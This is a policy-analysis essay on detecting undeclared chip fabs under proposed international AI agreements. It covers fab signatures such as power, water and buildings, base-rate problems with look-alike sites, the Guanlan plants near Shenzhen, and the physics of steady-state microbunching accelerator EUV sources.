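# Detecting chip fabs built around unconventional lithography, such as accelerator-driven EUV light sources

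## Chip lithography, AI agreements and the question of hidden fabs

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that measure 300 millimetres across in modern plants. Its machines build the chips up in layers. For each layer they deposit a film, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, print a pattern onto the resist, and etch away the film the pattern leaves exposed. Lithography is the printing step. A chip of the generation sold as "7 nanometre" goes through lithography more than 80 times, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter export controls on chipmaking tools. The industry measures a fab's output in wafers per month, which counts the wafers entering production rather than the working chips produced.

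The machine that does the printing is a scanner. It projects an image of the pattern onto the wafer, and for this it needs a light source, optics, and stages that hold and move the wafer with nanometre precision. How fine a pattern it can print depends mostly on the wavelength of the light:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The smallest half-pitch a scanner can print in a single exposure is k₁λ/NA. Half-pitch is the width of one line in a dense row of equal lines and gaps, λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The previous generation of scanners uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV) at 193 nanometres. The best of them put a film of water between lens and wafer (immersion), which raises NA to 1.35 and gives a minimum half-pitch of about 36 nanometres. Extreme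 ultraviolet light (EUV) has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and with an NA of 0.33 the minimum drops to about 10 nanometres. The densest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip has a half-pitch near 20 nanometres, which is too fine for a single DUV exposure but well within the range of a single EUV exposure.

EUV light is hard to produce and control. In commercial machines, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin every second, and the hot tin emits the light. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including glass, so the scanner must direct it with mirrors. Each machine contains over 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million.

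A fab without EUV can still print fine patterns through multi-patterning, which splits a dense layer into two or more sparse ones and exposes them in turn, each slightly offset from the last. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, used this method to produce and sell 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without EUV machines. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than the equivalent at TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader, and that as few as 20 per cent of the chips work. Each extra exposure also requires more etching and deposition, so a DUV fab needs more equipment than an EUV fab to finish the same number of wafers.

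A hypothetical small fab starts 1,000 wafers per month, and a hypothetical large one starts 20,000. In a 7-nanometre DUV process, a dozen or so critical layers need two to four exposures each, bringing the total across all layers to between 92 and 116 exposures per wafer. A modern immersion scanner running without pause could make about 200,000 exposures a month. At that rate, the large fab would need nine to twelve scanners. It would need more in practice, because scanners stop for maintenance and some layers need a different type. The small fab would keep one scanner busy about half the time.

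### Why AI agreements would watch the toolmakers

Several research groups have proposed agreements under which states would limit the training of the most powerful AI systems and check that others do the same. The proposals lean on hardware, because anyone can copy software and hardly anyone can make an advanced chip. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and confine any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to declared, monitored sites. (The H100 is an AI chip from the American firm Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

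Inspectors could look for secret data centres instead of tracking chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises against relying on this, partly because covert data centres may be hard to find and partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that if every new chip comes under control as it leaves the factory, states have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

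An undeclared fab, one that a party to the agreement hides from the others, would break that logic because it could keep supplying hidden data centres for years after the search had ended. A wafer has room for roughly 60 AI processors of the largest size a scanner can print, so at 1,000 wafers a month and a yield of 20 per cent, even the small reference fab would make about 12,000 working processors a month, or 144,000 a year. For comparison, the Chinese technology company Huawei had a reported target of 1.6 million such dies (single pieces of patterned silicon) for 2026. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses the same concern by being stricter about transfers of chipmaking equipment than about transfers of chips, since a chip is useful for a few years and a production line can make new ones for many.

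Scanners are the most concentrated part of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that makes EUV scanners, and it accounts for about 90 per cent of shipments of immersion DUV scanners. TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold, as long as production stays this concentrated.

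When scanners come from a sole supplier, a verifier can trace them instead of searching for the fab, because each one has a buyer, a delivery address and an installation crew. Scanners also need regular service. ASML's DUV machines in China require specialised maintenance roughly every six months, and ASML's own staff often provide it on site. A customer who wants to hide a scanner therefore has to hide it from the service staff or learn to maintain it without them.

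The arrangement already has gaps. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected one EUV machine had reached China (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, 2026). ASML strongly denied it, according to a Taiwanese report that relays Bloomberg (TechNews, *中方手上真的有 EUV？*, 2026). Even if the suspicion was wrong, the US government thought the location of a single machine worth raising with ASML's leadership, and a verifier would want to track machines that closely. It is probably too late to do this for DUV scanners. A small fab would need one or two, and Chinese firms own several hundred. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that they bought close to 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone.

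### Tools from outside the chain

A state that builds its own lithography tools places no orders with ASML and receives no service visits, so it would not leave the records that make scanners convenient to monitor. China has strong reasons to build its own tools, and export controls add to them. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that a bill before the US Congress to restrict DUV sales further would speed up Chinese development of competing technology. ASML has an interest in making this argument, since it expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, but the argument is plausible. Chinese engineers have already built a prototype EUV machine, as Semafor reported in December 2025, citing a Reuters investigation.

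Four families of technology could take the place of ASML's machines, in whole or in part:

- An accelerator source sends electrons at nearly the speed of light through magnets that bend or shake their path, which makes them emit EUV. One variant, steady-state microbunching (SSMB), keeps the electrons in a storage ring in very short, evenly spaced bunches so that they radiate together and far more strongly.
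- A plasma source heats tin until it glows at 13.5 nanometres, either with a laser alone, as ASML does (laser-produced plasma, LPP), or by vaporising the tin with a laser and heating the vapour with an electric discharge (laser-induced discharge plasma, LDP).
- Nanoimprint presses a patterned stamp into soft resist and needs no EUV at all.
- Electron-beam writing draws the pattern directly into the resist with a focused beam of electrons, much as a pen would, and for that reason is slow.

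Accelerators and plasmas supply only the light. A fab that used either would still need the mirrors, stages and the rest of the scanner, which may be as hard to make as the source. It would also have to buy or build machines for etching, deposition and inspection, and its processors would be of limited use for AI without high-bandwidth memory. Home-made lithography would therefore deprive a verifier of the best record in the supply chain, but these other needs would still leave some weaker records.

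### What it means to detect a fab

Without the supplier's records, other states would have to find the fab itself. Asking whether it is "detectable" then involves three questions, which can have different answers.

The first question is whether anyone notices the site. That requires a signature, meaning anything about a facility that an outsider can observe, such as its buildings, waste heat, power draw, purchases or staff. Large buildings are almost certain to be noticed, since commercial satellites repeatedly photograph most of the planet. But China has so many large industrial buildings that a picture of another one is, by itself, little evidence of a hidden fab.

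An analyst then has to recognise the site as a fab, but factories for display panels, solar cells, batteries and medicines also have clean rooms, heavy ventilation and deliveries of hazardous chemicals. A fab that makes older kinds of chips for cars looks even more like one that makes AI processors. Telling them apart may require a different kind of evidence, such as a purchase order or information from an engineer.

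Finally, a government that has convinced itself that a hidden fab exists must convince others, often without revealing how it knows. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, for example, Western intelligence agencies told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, about a secret reactor in Syria only after Israel had bombed it. Someone had identified the reactor well before the inspectors had any information to work with.

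How much proof a state needs depends on how it plans to respond. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) sets out graded responses to ambiguous signs of a violation: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of AI clusters, and partial penalties. A blurred heat image may justify a request for clarification but would hardly justify penalties. A site that other states notice but can never identify might therefore run for years while they do no more than ask about it.

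### Why look-alikes matter as much as signatures

A strong signature helps only if few innocent sites share it, as Koopmanschap and Barten show for data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs large cooling equipment, though the computers fit into some 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers stands out mainly beside a small building. A 1-megawatt data centre is harder to distinguish because it can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a hotel. Searching for smaller data centres also means checking more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts.

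Some invented numbers make the effect plain. Suppose that a country contains exactly one hidden fab, and that a screening method flags a real fab 90 per cent of the time and an innocent look-alike 1 per cent of the time. With N look-alikes, the chance that a flagged site is the fab comes to roughly

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01 × N)

With 20 look-alikes, the chance that a flagged site is a real fab is 82 per cent. With 1,000 it is 8 per cent, and with 30,000 it is 0.3 per cent, or about one real fab for every 330 false alarms. The method's error rates are the same in all three cases. If the analysts put the odds that a hidden fab exists at one in ten, the 82 per cent falls to about 31 per cent.

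Unconventional lithography can make a fab easier or harder to detect. A storage ring is large and unusual, but research institutes run such rings openly, so detection depends on how many there are and how closely a chipmaking ring resembles them. A fab with compact tools may have a weaker signature and far more buildings it could be mistaken for.

### How far published work has got

Specialists in verification have written much about data centres and declared fabs but little about undeclared fabs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) discusses inspecting chip factories to establish how many chips they produce and of what kind, which requires inspectors to know where the factories are. Baker gives undeclared fabs three bullet points. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives one line to monitoring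 for the construction of new fabs and rates its technological readiness as "high", which the paper defines as having no technological hurdle to attempting it. The rating does not estimate how often such monitoring would succeed.

These specialists tend to be reassuring when they take a position. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because such fabs are too complex and too large to build in secret, and they expect this to hold for some years. Barnett considers a new way of making chips without massive fabs speculative and unlikely in the near term, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Both judgements are reasonable for the industry as it stands, but neither comes with a calculation. A fab of 1,000 wafers per month is also much smaller than the plants that supply Nvidia, and a government that wants chips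 outside an agreement may settle for less advanced ones. Scher and colleagues call the supply chain hard to replicate in secret, but note that China has an emerging chain of its own.

In this literature, lithography almost always means ASML's EUV scanner, treated as something to count and control. Working out what a fab would look like from outside if its light came from a storage ring, or if it used no EUV at all, takes engineering data on the floor area and power draw of working fabs, the size and staffing of existing rings, and the wafers per hour that imprint and electron-beam tools achieve. These figures mostly describe installations whose owners wanted to keep costs down and had no reason to hide them. A state building a secret fab would choose differently, and SMIC's reported yields suggest how much waste a determined state will tolerate.

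## What an outside observer can see of a conventional chip fab

The most detailed public descriptions of fabs come from the United States, where federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a project before they subsidise it. The fullest is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025). It covers four fabs that the American memory-chip maker Micron is building near Syracuse, and includes details such as roof heights and the number of parking spaces. Each fab would start about 13,000 wafers a week, or 56,000 a month, nearly three times as many as the large reference fab.

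These figures are projections, and memory chips require a different mix of production steps from processors. TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, already makes processors, so it provides a partial check. AnandTech's *TSMC to Receive $6.6B Under US CHIPS Act* infers that each fab there can process around 25,000 wafers per month.

### Buildings and gas yards

Each Micron fab would cover 111,000 square metres, about the area of 16 football pitches. Half of that would be cleanroom, a hall where constantly filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. The building would be 45 metres high, mostly because fans and filters sit above the cleanroom and pumps and pipework below it.

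The supporting buildings and yards take up more than twice as much ground as the fab itself. Each fab at the site gets a central utility building of 41,000 square metres for cooling, heating, compressed air and emergency generators, as well as its own chemical stores, water treatment works, electrical yard and gas yard. The department's figures add up to about 36 hectares of buildings and yards per fab, including the fab itself.

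From above, a fab building could pass for a large warehouse, so an analyst would look for the combination of the building and its supporting facilities. The gas yard is probably the most useful of these. Fabs flush their machines with very pure nitrogen, and at Micron's scale it is more efficient to extract the gas from the air on site than to truck it in. The equipment includes columns 52 metres tall, higher than the fab. Steelworks and chemical plants have similar columns, but few of them stand beside a windowless hall with a large water-purification plant. A small fab could run on delivered nitrogen, so the absence of columns would not rule out a small fab.

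### Electricity and heat

The first Micron fab would use up to 3,261 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, or a constant draw of about 370 megawatts. All four fabs together would use 15,674 gigawatt-hours a year, more than all customers in the surrounding zone of the New York grid used in total in 2023.

A load of that size needs its own connection to the high-voltage network. The local utility plans to enlarge a nearby substation by about four hectares and run 345-kilovolt lines from it to the site, where each fab has a 1.6-hectare electrical yard. The lines will lie at least 1.8 metres underground, so satellite images would show the substation and the yards but not the connection between them. Grid operators have much more information. New York's grid operator, for example, counts the first two Micron fabs as the largest of several big loads it expects to connect by 2030. A foreign government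 might not be able to obtain such records in a country that wanted to hide a fab.

Almost all the electricity a fab uses ends up as heat, and cooling towers carry most of it away. A fab runs day and night all year, so its heat output is steadier than that of factories that stop for nights or weekends, but data centres are just as steady.

The U.S. Department of Commerce expects production machines to use 41 per cent of a fab's power, air handling and water treatment 31 per cent, nitrogen and other gas systems 24 per cent, and offices and everything else 4 per cent. TrendForce (2025) reports a similar split for TSMC, with 46.1 per cent for production machines and 53.9 per cent for supporting systems.

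### Water, chemicals and exhaust

Fabs repeatedly rinse wafers with ultrapure water, which contains almost no dissolved minerals or particles. The first Micron fab would take in about 30,000 cubic metres of fresh water a day. At full size, the campus would take in 182,000 cubic metres a day, more than the regional water authority now supplies to all its customers on an average day. The authority plans a new 35-kilometre water main, and the county is building a separate treatment plant for the wastewater.

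TSMC's first Phoenix fab uses about 18,000 cubic metres of water a day, according to Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025). Per wafer, that is somewhat more than Micron's first fab uses and somewhat less than Micron's whole campus, so the two companies' figures agree fairly well. TSMC is building a plant to turn industrial wastewater back into ultrapure water, at an initial recycling rate of 85 per cent. Recycling makes water consumption a less reliable guide to a fab's size because it reduces the flow through the city's pipes, but it also adds another large building to the site.

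Chemicals arrive in trucks that look like those delivering to any chemical works. Micron expects to store 43 tonnes of toxic gases, 114 tonnes of flammable gases and over 500 tonnes of peroxide at each fab. The list of hazardous substances includes silane, dichlorosilane, chlorine and hydrogen fluoride. A chemist could learn a good deal from such a list, though makers of solar cells and display panels buy several of the same substances.

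A fab's exhaust is harder to use from a distance. Scrubbers wash acids and ammonia out of the air before it leaves the building, and other units remove solvents. The US Environmental Protection Agency's notice *Micron New York Semiconductor Manufacturing* puts the yearly emissions of the first two fabs at 374 US tons of nitrogen oxides and 288 of volatile organic compounds. A large coal-fired power station can emit thousands of tons of nitrogen oxides a year, so in an industrial region a satellite would have trouble separating a fab's exhaust from other emissions.

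### People and construction time

Each Micron fab needs at least 2,000 manufacturing employees, working in five shifts to keep production running around the clock. The finished campus would employ 9,005 people and have 11,600 parking spaces. Satellite images show car parks clearly, and an analyst can count the cars even at night. A workforce this size can also be detected without satellites, through job advertisements, professional profiles and former employees who talk.

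A fab is easiest to observe during construction. For the Micron campus, contractors will clear 180 hectares of trees and bring in almost seven million cubic metres of fill, and 60 rail wagons a day will be unloaded at a new yard. Up to 4,200 construction workers will be on site at peak. But the exterior work on each fab, including the foundations and shell, takes only about a year. Most of the remaining work is indoors, and satellites can see little of it besides deliveries to the site.

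A fab takes three to five years to go from first groundwork to first wafers. Micron originally allowed a little over three years for its first fab, but has since delayed its first two fabs by two to three years, according to the construction news service ConstructConnect. The first is now due to begin operating in late 2030, according to CNY Signal, a local outlet. TSMC broke ground in Phoenix in April 2021, according to NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC AZ* (2024), and planned to start making chips there in the first half of 2025. An observer with regular satellite coverage therefore has hundreds of chances to photograph a large fab before it produces anything.

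### How much of the power goes to lithography

Changing the lithography can alter a fab's power draw only as far as lithography contributes to it. A single EUV scanner uses up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year, equivalent to a constant 1.16 megawatts, according to figures from the consultancy TechInsights reported by van Gerven (2025) in *Shining brighter*. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* is consistent with this. It gives 5.5 kilowatt-hours for each pass of a wafer through the NXE:3800E scanner, measured in 2025, which comes to 1.21 megawatts at 220 wafers an hour.

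EUV equipment's share of a whole fab's electricity use is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Each EUV chipmaking tool consumes as much power as a small city* puts it at about 11 per cent, again on TechInsights' estimates. The ASML and Micron figures imply only about 2 per cent for a wafer that passes through an EUV scanner 20 times. Those passes use 110 kilowatt-hours, while Micron's planned consumption works out at 4,800 to 5,800 kilowatt-hours per wafer.

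Part of the gap probably comes from the scanners, since older models use more energy per wafer and scanners draw power even when idle. The fabs also differ. TechInsights expects 59 fabs with EUV to use 54,000 gigawatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of about 104 megawatts each. Eleven per cent of that would power roughly ten scanners per fab, more than the large reference fab would need. Neither estimate includes the DUV scanners that print the less demanding layers.

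On either estimate, a fab that stopped using EUV would cut its electricity use by little more than a tenth and still need nearly all its buildings, water and gases. A new light source could use more electricity than the fab had saved. An extra 10 megawatts would be hard to notice in a fab that draws 150, but it could double the consumption of a very small one.

### Two reference fabs

The small reference fab, at 1,000 wafers per month, looks negligible beside the industry's large plants. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. The small fab would add less than 2 per cent to that.

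Its output would still matter to an agreement that counts AI chips in small numbers. With 60 large dies on each wafer and a yield of 50 per cent, it would make

1,000 × 60 × 0.5 × 12 = 360,000 working dies a year.

That is two and a half times the number at a 20 per cent yield, and more than a fifth of Huawei's reported target for 2026. The large reference fab would make 7.2 million dies a year at a 50 per cent yield.

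High-bandwidth memory might limit the small fab's output more than its yield would. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor combines two dies with eight stacks of this memory, so 360,000 dies would need about 1.4 million stacks. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main maker of working memory, would produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026. A hidden processor fab would have to divert a large part of that output, use slower memory or rely on a second hidden plant. As CXMT's production grows, a diversion of this size would become easier to overlook.

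Micron's figures allow a rough estimate of floor area and power. Its fabs need about one square metre of cleanroom and 6.6 to 7.9 kilowatts for each wafer they start per month. At 20,000 wafers a month, a fab would therefore need about 20,000 square metres of cleanroom and draw 130 to 160 megawatts. Processors may need more steps than memory chips, and a fab that relies on multi-patterning certainly needs more machines. Reasonable ranges for the large reference fab are therefore 20,000 to 40,000 square metres and 100 to 200 megawatts.

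By the same arithmetic, the small fab would have 1,000 square metres of cleanroom and draw about 7 megawatts, which is almost certainly too little. A fab needs at least one of every kind of machine in its process, however few wafers it starts. If the minimum set is 150 machines and each takes 20 to 30 square metres, including the space around it, the cleanroom covers 3,000 to 4,500 square metres. The U.S. Department of Commerce treats a fab's energy use as proportional to its cleanroom area, and at Micron's ratio the small fab would draw 20 to 30 megawatts. Machines that stand idle much of the time use less, so 10 to 30 megawatts is a fair range. The number of machines is an assumption and could easily be wrong by half in either direction.

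Pilot lines, where companies develop a process before they produce in volume, depart from simple scaling for the same reason. They have a nearly complete set of machines and use each one lightly. The Japanese start-up Rapidus is at this stage. It has installed an EUV scanner at its Hokkaido fab and plans volume production for 2027, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter*. Staffing does not shrink in proportion either. Micron's ratio would give the small fab about 35 manufacturing employees, but a few hundred is more likely, because 35 are too few to cover five shifts, let alone maintain 150 different machines.

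Small fabs therefore make chips at a higher cost. The Department of Commerce concluded that Micron needed at least four large fabs on one site to be competitive, because sharing utilities and keeping machines fully used lowers the cost of each wafer. Most of the fabs that analysts have learned to recognise are huge for this reason, but a hidden fab would not have to compete on price, so it could be smaller.

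If its supporting yards were in the same proportion as Micron's, the small fab would occupy two to three hectares, no more than an ordinary factory. Its power draw would be conspicuous for a building of that size, since it would use at least as much as the 10-megawatt data centres that analysts hope to find by their cooling equipment.

### How many scanners each fab needs

A scanner's speed depends on how quickly it can deliver enough light to the resist:

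time per wafer = (dose × exposed area) / power reaching the wafer + handling time

Dose is the energy the resist needs per square centimetre. Handling time is the time the scanner spends on everything other than exposure, including loading and aligning the wafer and moving from one field to the next.

If the dose is 30 millijoules per square centimetre and the exposed area is 700 square centimetres, nearly the whole wafer, the wafer has to absorb 21 joules. An EUV mirror reflects about 70 per cent of the light at best, and the light bounces off roughly ten mirrors and the patterned mask before it reaches the wafer, which leaves 0.7¹¹, or 2 per cent. If half of that is lost to filters, residual gas and stray light, 1 per cent arrives. ASML's machines entered volume production in 2018 with a source power of 250 watts, according to Sacra's *EUV power drives ASML vulnerabilities*. At that power,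 2.5 watts reach the wafer and the exposure takes 8.4 seconds.

The throughput of current machines gives a rough estimate of handling time. Parameter's *ASML Stock EUV Light Source Breakthrough* (2026) reports 220 wafers an hour from a 600-watt source, or one every 16.4 seconds. On the same assumptions, exposure takes 3.5 of those seconds and handling takes the other 12.9. A 250-watt scanner with the same handling time would need 21.3 seconds per wafer and process about 170 an hour.

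That may be too optimistic. ASML expects to reach 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade with a 1,000-watt source, but these assumptions give only 240. Either ASML also plans to speed up wafer handling, or exposure takes up more of the time than assumed. If the stronger source accounted for the whole improvement, handling would take just 2.7 seconds per wafer, and a 250-watt scanner would process only about 100 wafers an hour. The true figure for a 250-watt scanner is probably between 100 and 170.

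With 20 EUV layers, the small fab makes 20,000 EUV exposures a month, or about 28 an hour, which would take up a quarter or less of one 250-watt scanner's time. The large fab needs about 560 exposures an hour. If its scanners run 80 per cent of the time, it needs five to seven 250-watt scanners, or four of the current model, which exposes 220 wafers an hour. Both fabs also need DUV scanners for the other layers.

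Weaker light sources widen the difference between the small fab and the large one. At 50 watts, a scanner would process between 22 and 66 wafers an hour. The small fab would then need one or two scanners, but the large one would need between 11 and 33, each with its own set of mirrors and stages. A state with a poor light source and few good mirrors could therefore equip a small fab long before it could equip a large one. A source of somewhere between 20 and 80 watts would be enough for a small fab with a single scanner.

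| | Small reference fab | Large reference fab |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Working large dies a year, at 50% yield | 360,000 | 7.2 million |
| Cleanroom, square metres | 3,000–4,500 | 20,000–40,000 |
| Electricity, megawatts | 10–30 | 100–200 |
| Fresh water, cubic metres a day | 500–2,500 | 11,000–16,000 |
| Staff | a few hundred | around 1,000 |
| EUV exposures an hour, at 20 layers | 28 | 560 |
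| EUV scanners with a 250-watt source | 1 | 5–7 |
| EUV scanners with a 50-watt source | 1–2 | 11–33 |

The water figures hold only if water use per wafer, or per megawatt in the small fab's upper range, is close to that of the American plants. Heavy recycling would lower the figures.

### The Guanlan fabs

In May 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Huawei was behind three new chip plants in Guanlan, on the outskirts of Shenzhen. The newspaper's reporters had compared satellite images from 2022 and April 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*. The images showed that a very large complex had gone up quickly on land where building began in 2022, and that the three plants shared a distinctive architectural style, which suggested a common developer.

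The satellite images did not show who ran the plants or what they would make, so the reporters visited the area and talked to people with knowledge of the project, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*. These people said Huawei operated one site and would use it to make 7-nanometre phone and AI processors, the first high-end chips it had manufactured itself. The other two sites belonged to SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking machines, and SwaySure, which makes memory, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*.

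Huawei denies any connection with the two companies, but TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi* reports that industry experts describe investment, shared staff and shared technology. Official records do little to settle the matter, since the Chinese company register lists SiCarrier as wholly owned by an investment fund of the city of Shenzhen, while the US Department of Commerce lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" among SiCarrier's aliases (Sinocities, *China’s Chip Cities*).

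Even the central claim is disputed. Sources told the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES that the fab the *Financial Times* attributed to Huawei was probably SwaySure's. The Korean outlet *The Elec*, which also worked from satellite images, concluded that SwaySure runs three fabs. If SwaySure does run the disputed plant, it may make memory there instead of AI processors. That difference would matter a great deal to a verifier, but satellite images don't show it.

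The Guanlan plants were less hidden than an undeclared fab would be. They stand in the suburbs of one of China's largest cities, and rumours that Huawei was involved in five chip plants were already circulating in 2023. The case therefore tests how well outsiders can identify a fab they have already noticed, under fairly easy conditions. Journalists took about three years from the start of construction to publish a detailed account, part of which remains contested. Intelligence agencies may have known more, and earlier.

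Equipment purchases provided more evidence. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, when it was the world's fourth-largest buyer. Foreign suppliers would almost certainly notice a new customer of that size. They would know much less about one SwaySure fab, which reportedly uses only machines that SiCarrier made in China.

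## How a particle accelerator can make light for chipmaking

The small reference fab could run on an EUV source of 20 to 80 watts. The large one needs a total of 1,250 to 1,750 watts across five to seven scanners. Fast electrons could replace hot tin as the source of this light. For decades, research institutes have run storage rings, which keep electrons circulating for hours, and have used the electrons' radiation to study materials.

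These rings produce too little EUV for chipmaking. Even with a current of 1 ampere, which is high for a storage ring, a two-metre array of magnets would give only a few watts at the right wavelength. Physicists at Tsinghua University in Beijing want to use SSMB to get more than a kilowatt from a similar current.

### Getting the right wavelength

The magnet array is an undulator, a row of magnets whose north and south poles alternate. Electrons flying through it swing from side to side and emit light in a narrow forward beam. The wavelength of that light is

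λ = λᵤ × (1 + K²/2) / (2γ²)

Here λᵤ is the undulator period, the distance over which the magnet pattern repeats. γ is the electron's total energy divided by its rest energy of 0.511 MeV (million electronvolts). K measures how hard the magnets shake the electron and equals 0.934 × the peak field in tesla × the period in centimetres.

The factor 2γ² is why an undulator with a period of centimetres can produce light with a wavelength of nanometres. An electron at 400 MeV has a γ of 783, so relativity makes the undulator 783 times shorter in the electron's frame of reference. The electron also flies almost as fast as the light it emits, so the waves ahead of it bunch up and become shorter by a further factor of about 1,566. Together the two effects divide the period by 1.2 million, so a period of 1 centimetre gives a wavelength of 8.2 nanometres. The K term lengthens the wave, because swinging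 from side to side slows the electron's forward motion.

Reaching 13.5 nanometres with a 1-centimetre period requires 1 + K²/2 to equal 1.65, so K is about 1.1. That takes a peak field of 1.2 tesla, which is hard to achieve with magnets packed so closely. At 600 MeV, a 2-centimetre period needs only 0.7 tesla. However, higher-energy electrons are harder to influence with a laser, which is central to SSMB.

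### Why radiating in step multiplies the power

Each electron emits a small wave. If the electrons are scattered at random, their waves partly cancel, and the total power grows in proportion to the number of electrons, N. If the crests line up, the fields add. Power depends on the square of the field, so a thousand electrons in step emit a million times as much as one, where a thousand scattered electrons emit only a thousand times as much. In general,

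power = (power of one electron) × [N + N(N − 1) × b²]

The bunching factor b runs from 0, for evenly spread electrons, to 1, for electrons that all sit at the same point. For a bell-shaped bunch whose length has a standard deviation of σ,

b = exp[−½ (2πσ/λ)²]

With σ at 3 nanometres and λ at 13.5, b is 0.38. Doubling the bunch length to 6 nanometres lowers b to 0.02 and cuts the coherent part of the power by a factor of about 350. When σ equals the wavelength, the bunch gives practically no coherent light. An EUV ring therefore needs bunches of a few nanometres, while those in existing rings are millimetres long.

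At a current of 1 ampere, with one microbunch for every 1,064 nanometres of beam (a common infrared laser wavelength), each microbunch holds about 22,000 electrons. If b is 0.38, they emit roughly 3,000 times as much light as they would if they were randomly spaced. The real gain is smaller because waves from the edges of the beam do not line up perfectly with those from its centre. But even a gain of a few hundred times would raise a few watts to nearly a kilowatt.

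### One turn around the ring

In an ordinary storage ring, a metal chamber filled with radio waves gathers the electrons into bunches and replaces the energy they lose as light. At the Metrology Light Source in Berlin, the bunches are about a centimetre long and 60 centimetres apart, according to the Adlershof science park, where the ring is located. SSMB bunches the electrons with laser light instead. *Steady-State Micro-Bunching based on Transverse-Longitudinal Coupling* (Deng, Chao and colleagues, 2024) notes that the laser's wavelength is a million times shorter than that of the radio waves, so the bunches are correspondingly shorter.

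On each turn, the electrons go through roughly this sequence:

1. They pass through an undulator together with a laser beam. Because they are swinging from side to side, they can exchange energy with the light, and each one gains or loses a little depending on where it sits in the laser wave.
2. Electrons with different energies then take slightly different times to travel through the next magnets. Those behind catch up and those ahead drop back, so they gather into one microbunch per laser wavelength.
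3. In designs for EUV, further magnets squeeze the microbunches to a few nanometres just before they enter a second undulator, the radiator, where they emit the EUV.
4. In the newer designs, another laser then reverses the energy changes that the first one made, so that the beam leaves much as it arrived.
5. A radio-frequency chamber or a similar device replaces the energy the electrons have lost, and the next turn begins.

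In a ring 150 metres around, this happens two million times a second, so the EUV comes out as an almost continuous beam.

A free-electron laser, the other main type of accelerator light source, also relies on microbunches. Its undulator is much longer, and the light inside builds up until it is strong enough to bunch the electrons itself. This produces extremely strong pulses but disturbs the beam too much for it to be reused straight away. An SSMB radiator is only a few metres long, so each pass yields less light but disturbs the beam little enough for the ring to absorb the effect. The ring makes up for the lower yield by using the same electrons repeatedly.

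### Tsinghua's designs

The group has published several sets of design values. *High-Power SSMB-EUV Source Development at Tsinghua University* (Deng, 2022) describes a ring for at least 400 MeV with microbunches 3 nanometres long. *Useful Formulas and Example Parameters Set* (Deng, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a more compact ring with higher energy and microbunches of 2 nanometres. In *Low Longitudinal Emittance and Steady-State Micro-Bunching Storage Rings* (2024), Deng settled on about 600 MeV.

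| | 2022 | 2023, compact | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron energy, MeV | at least 400 | 800 | about 600 |
| Circumference, metres | about 150 | 100 or less | 150–200 |
| Average current, amperes | at least 1 | 1.5 | about 1 |
| Laser power stored in the ring, kilowatts | about 1,000 (long-term goal) | 141 | about 600 |
| EUV power, kilowatts | more than 1 | 1 | about 1 |

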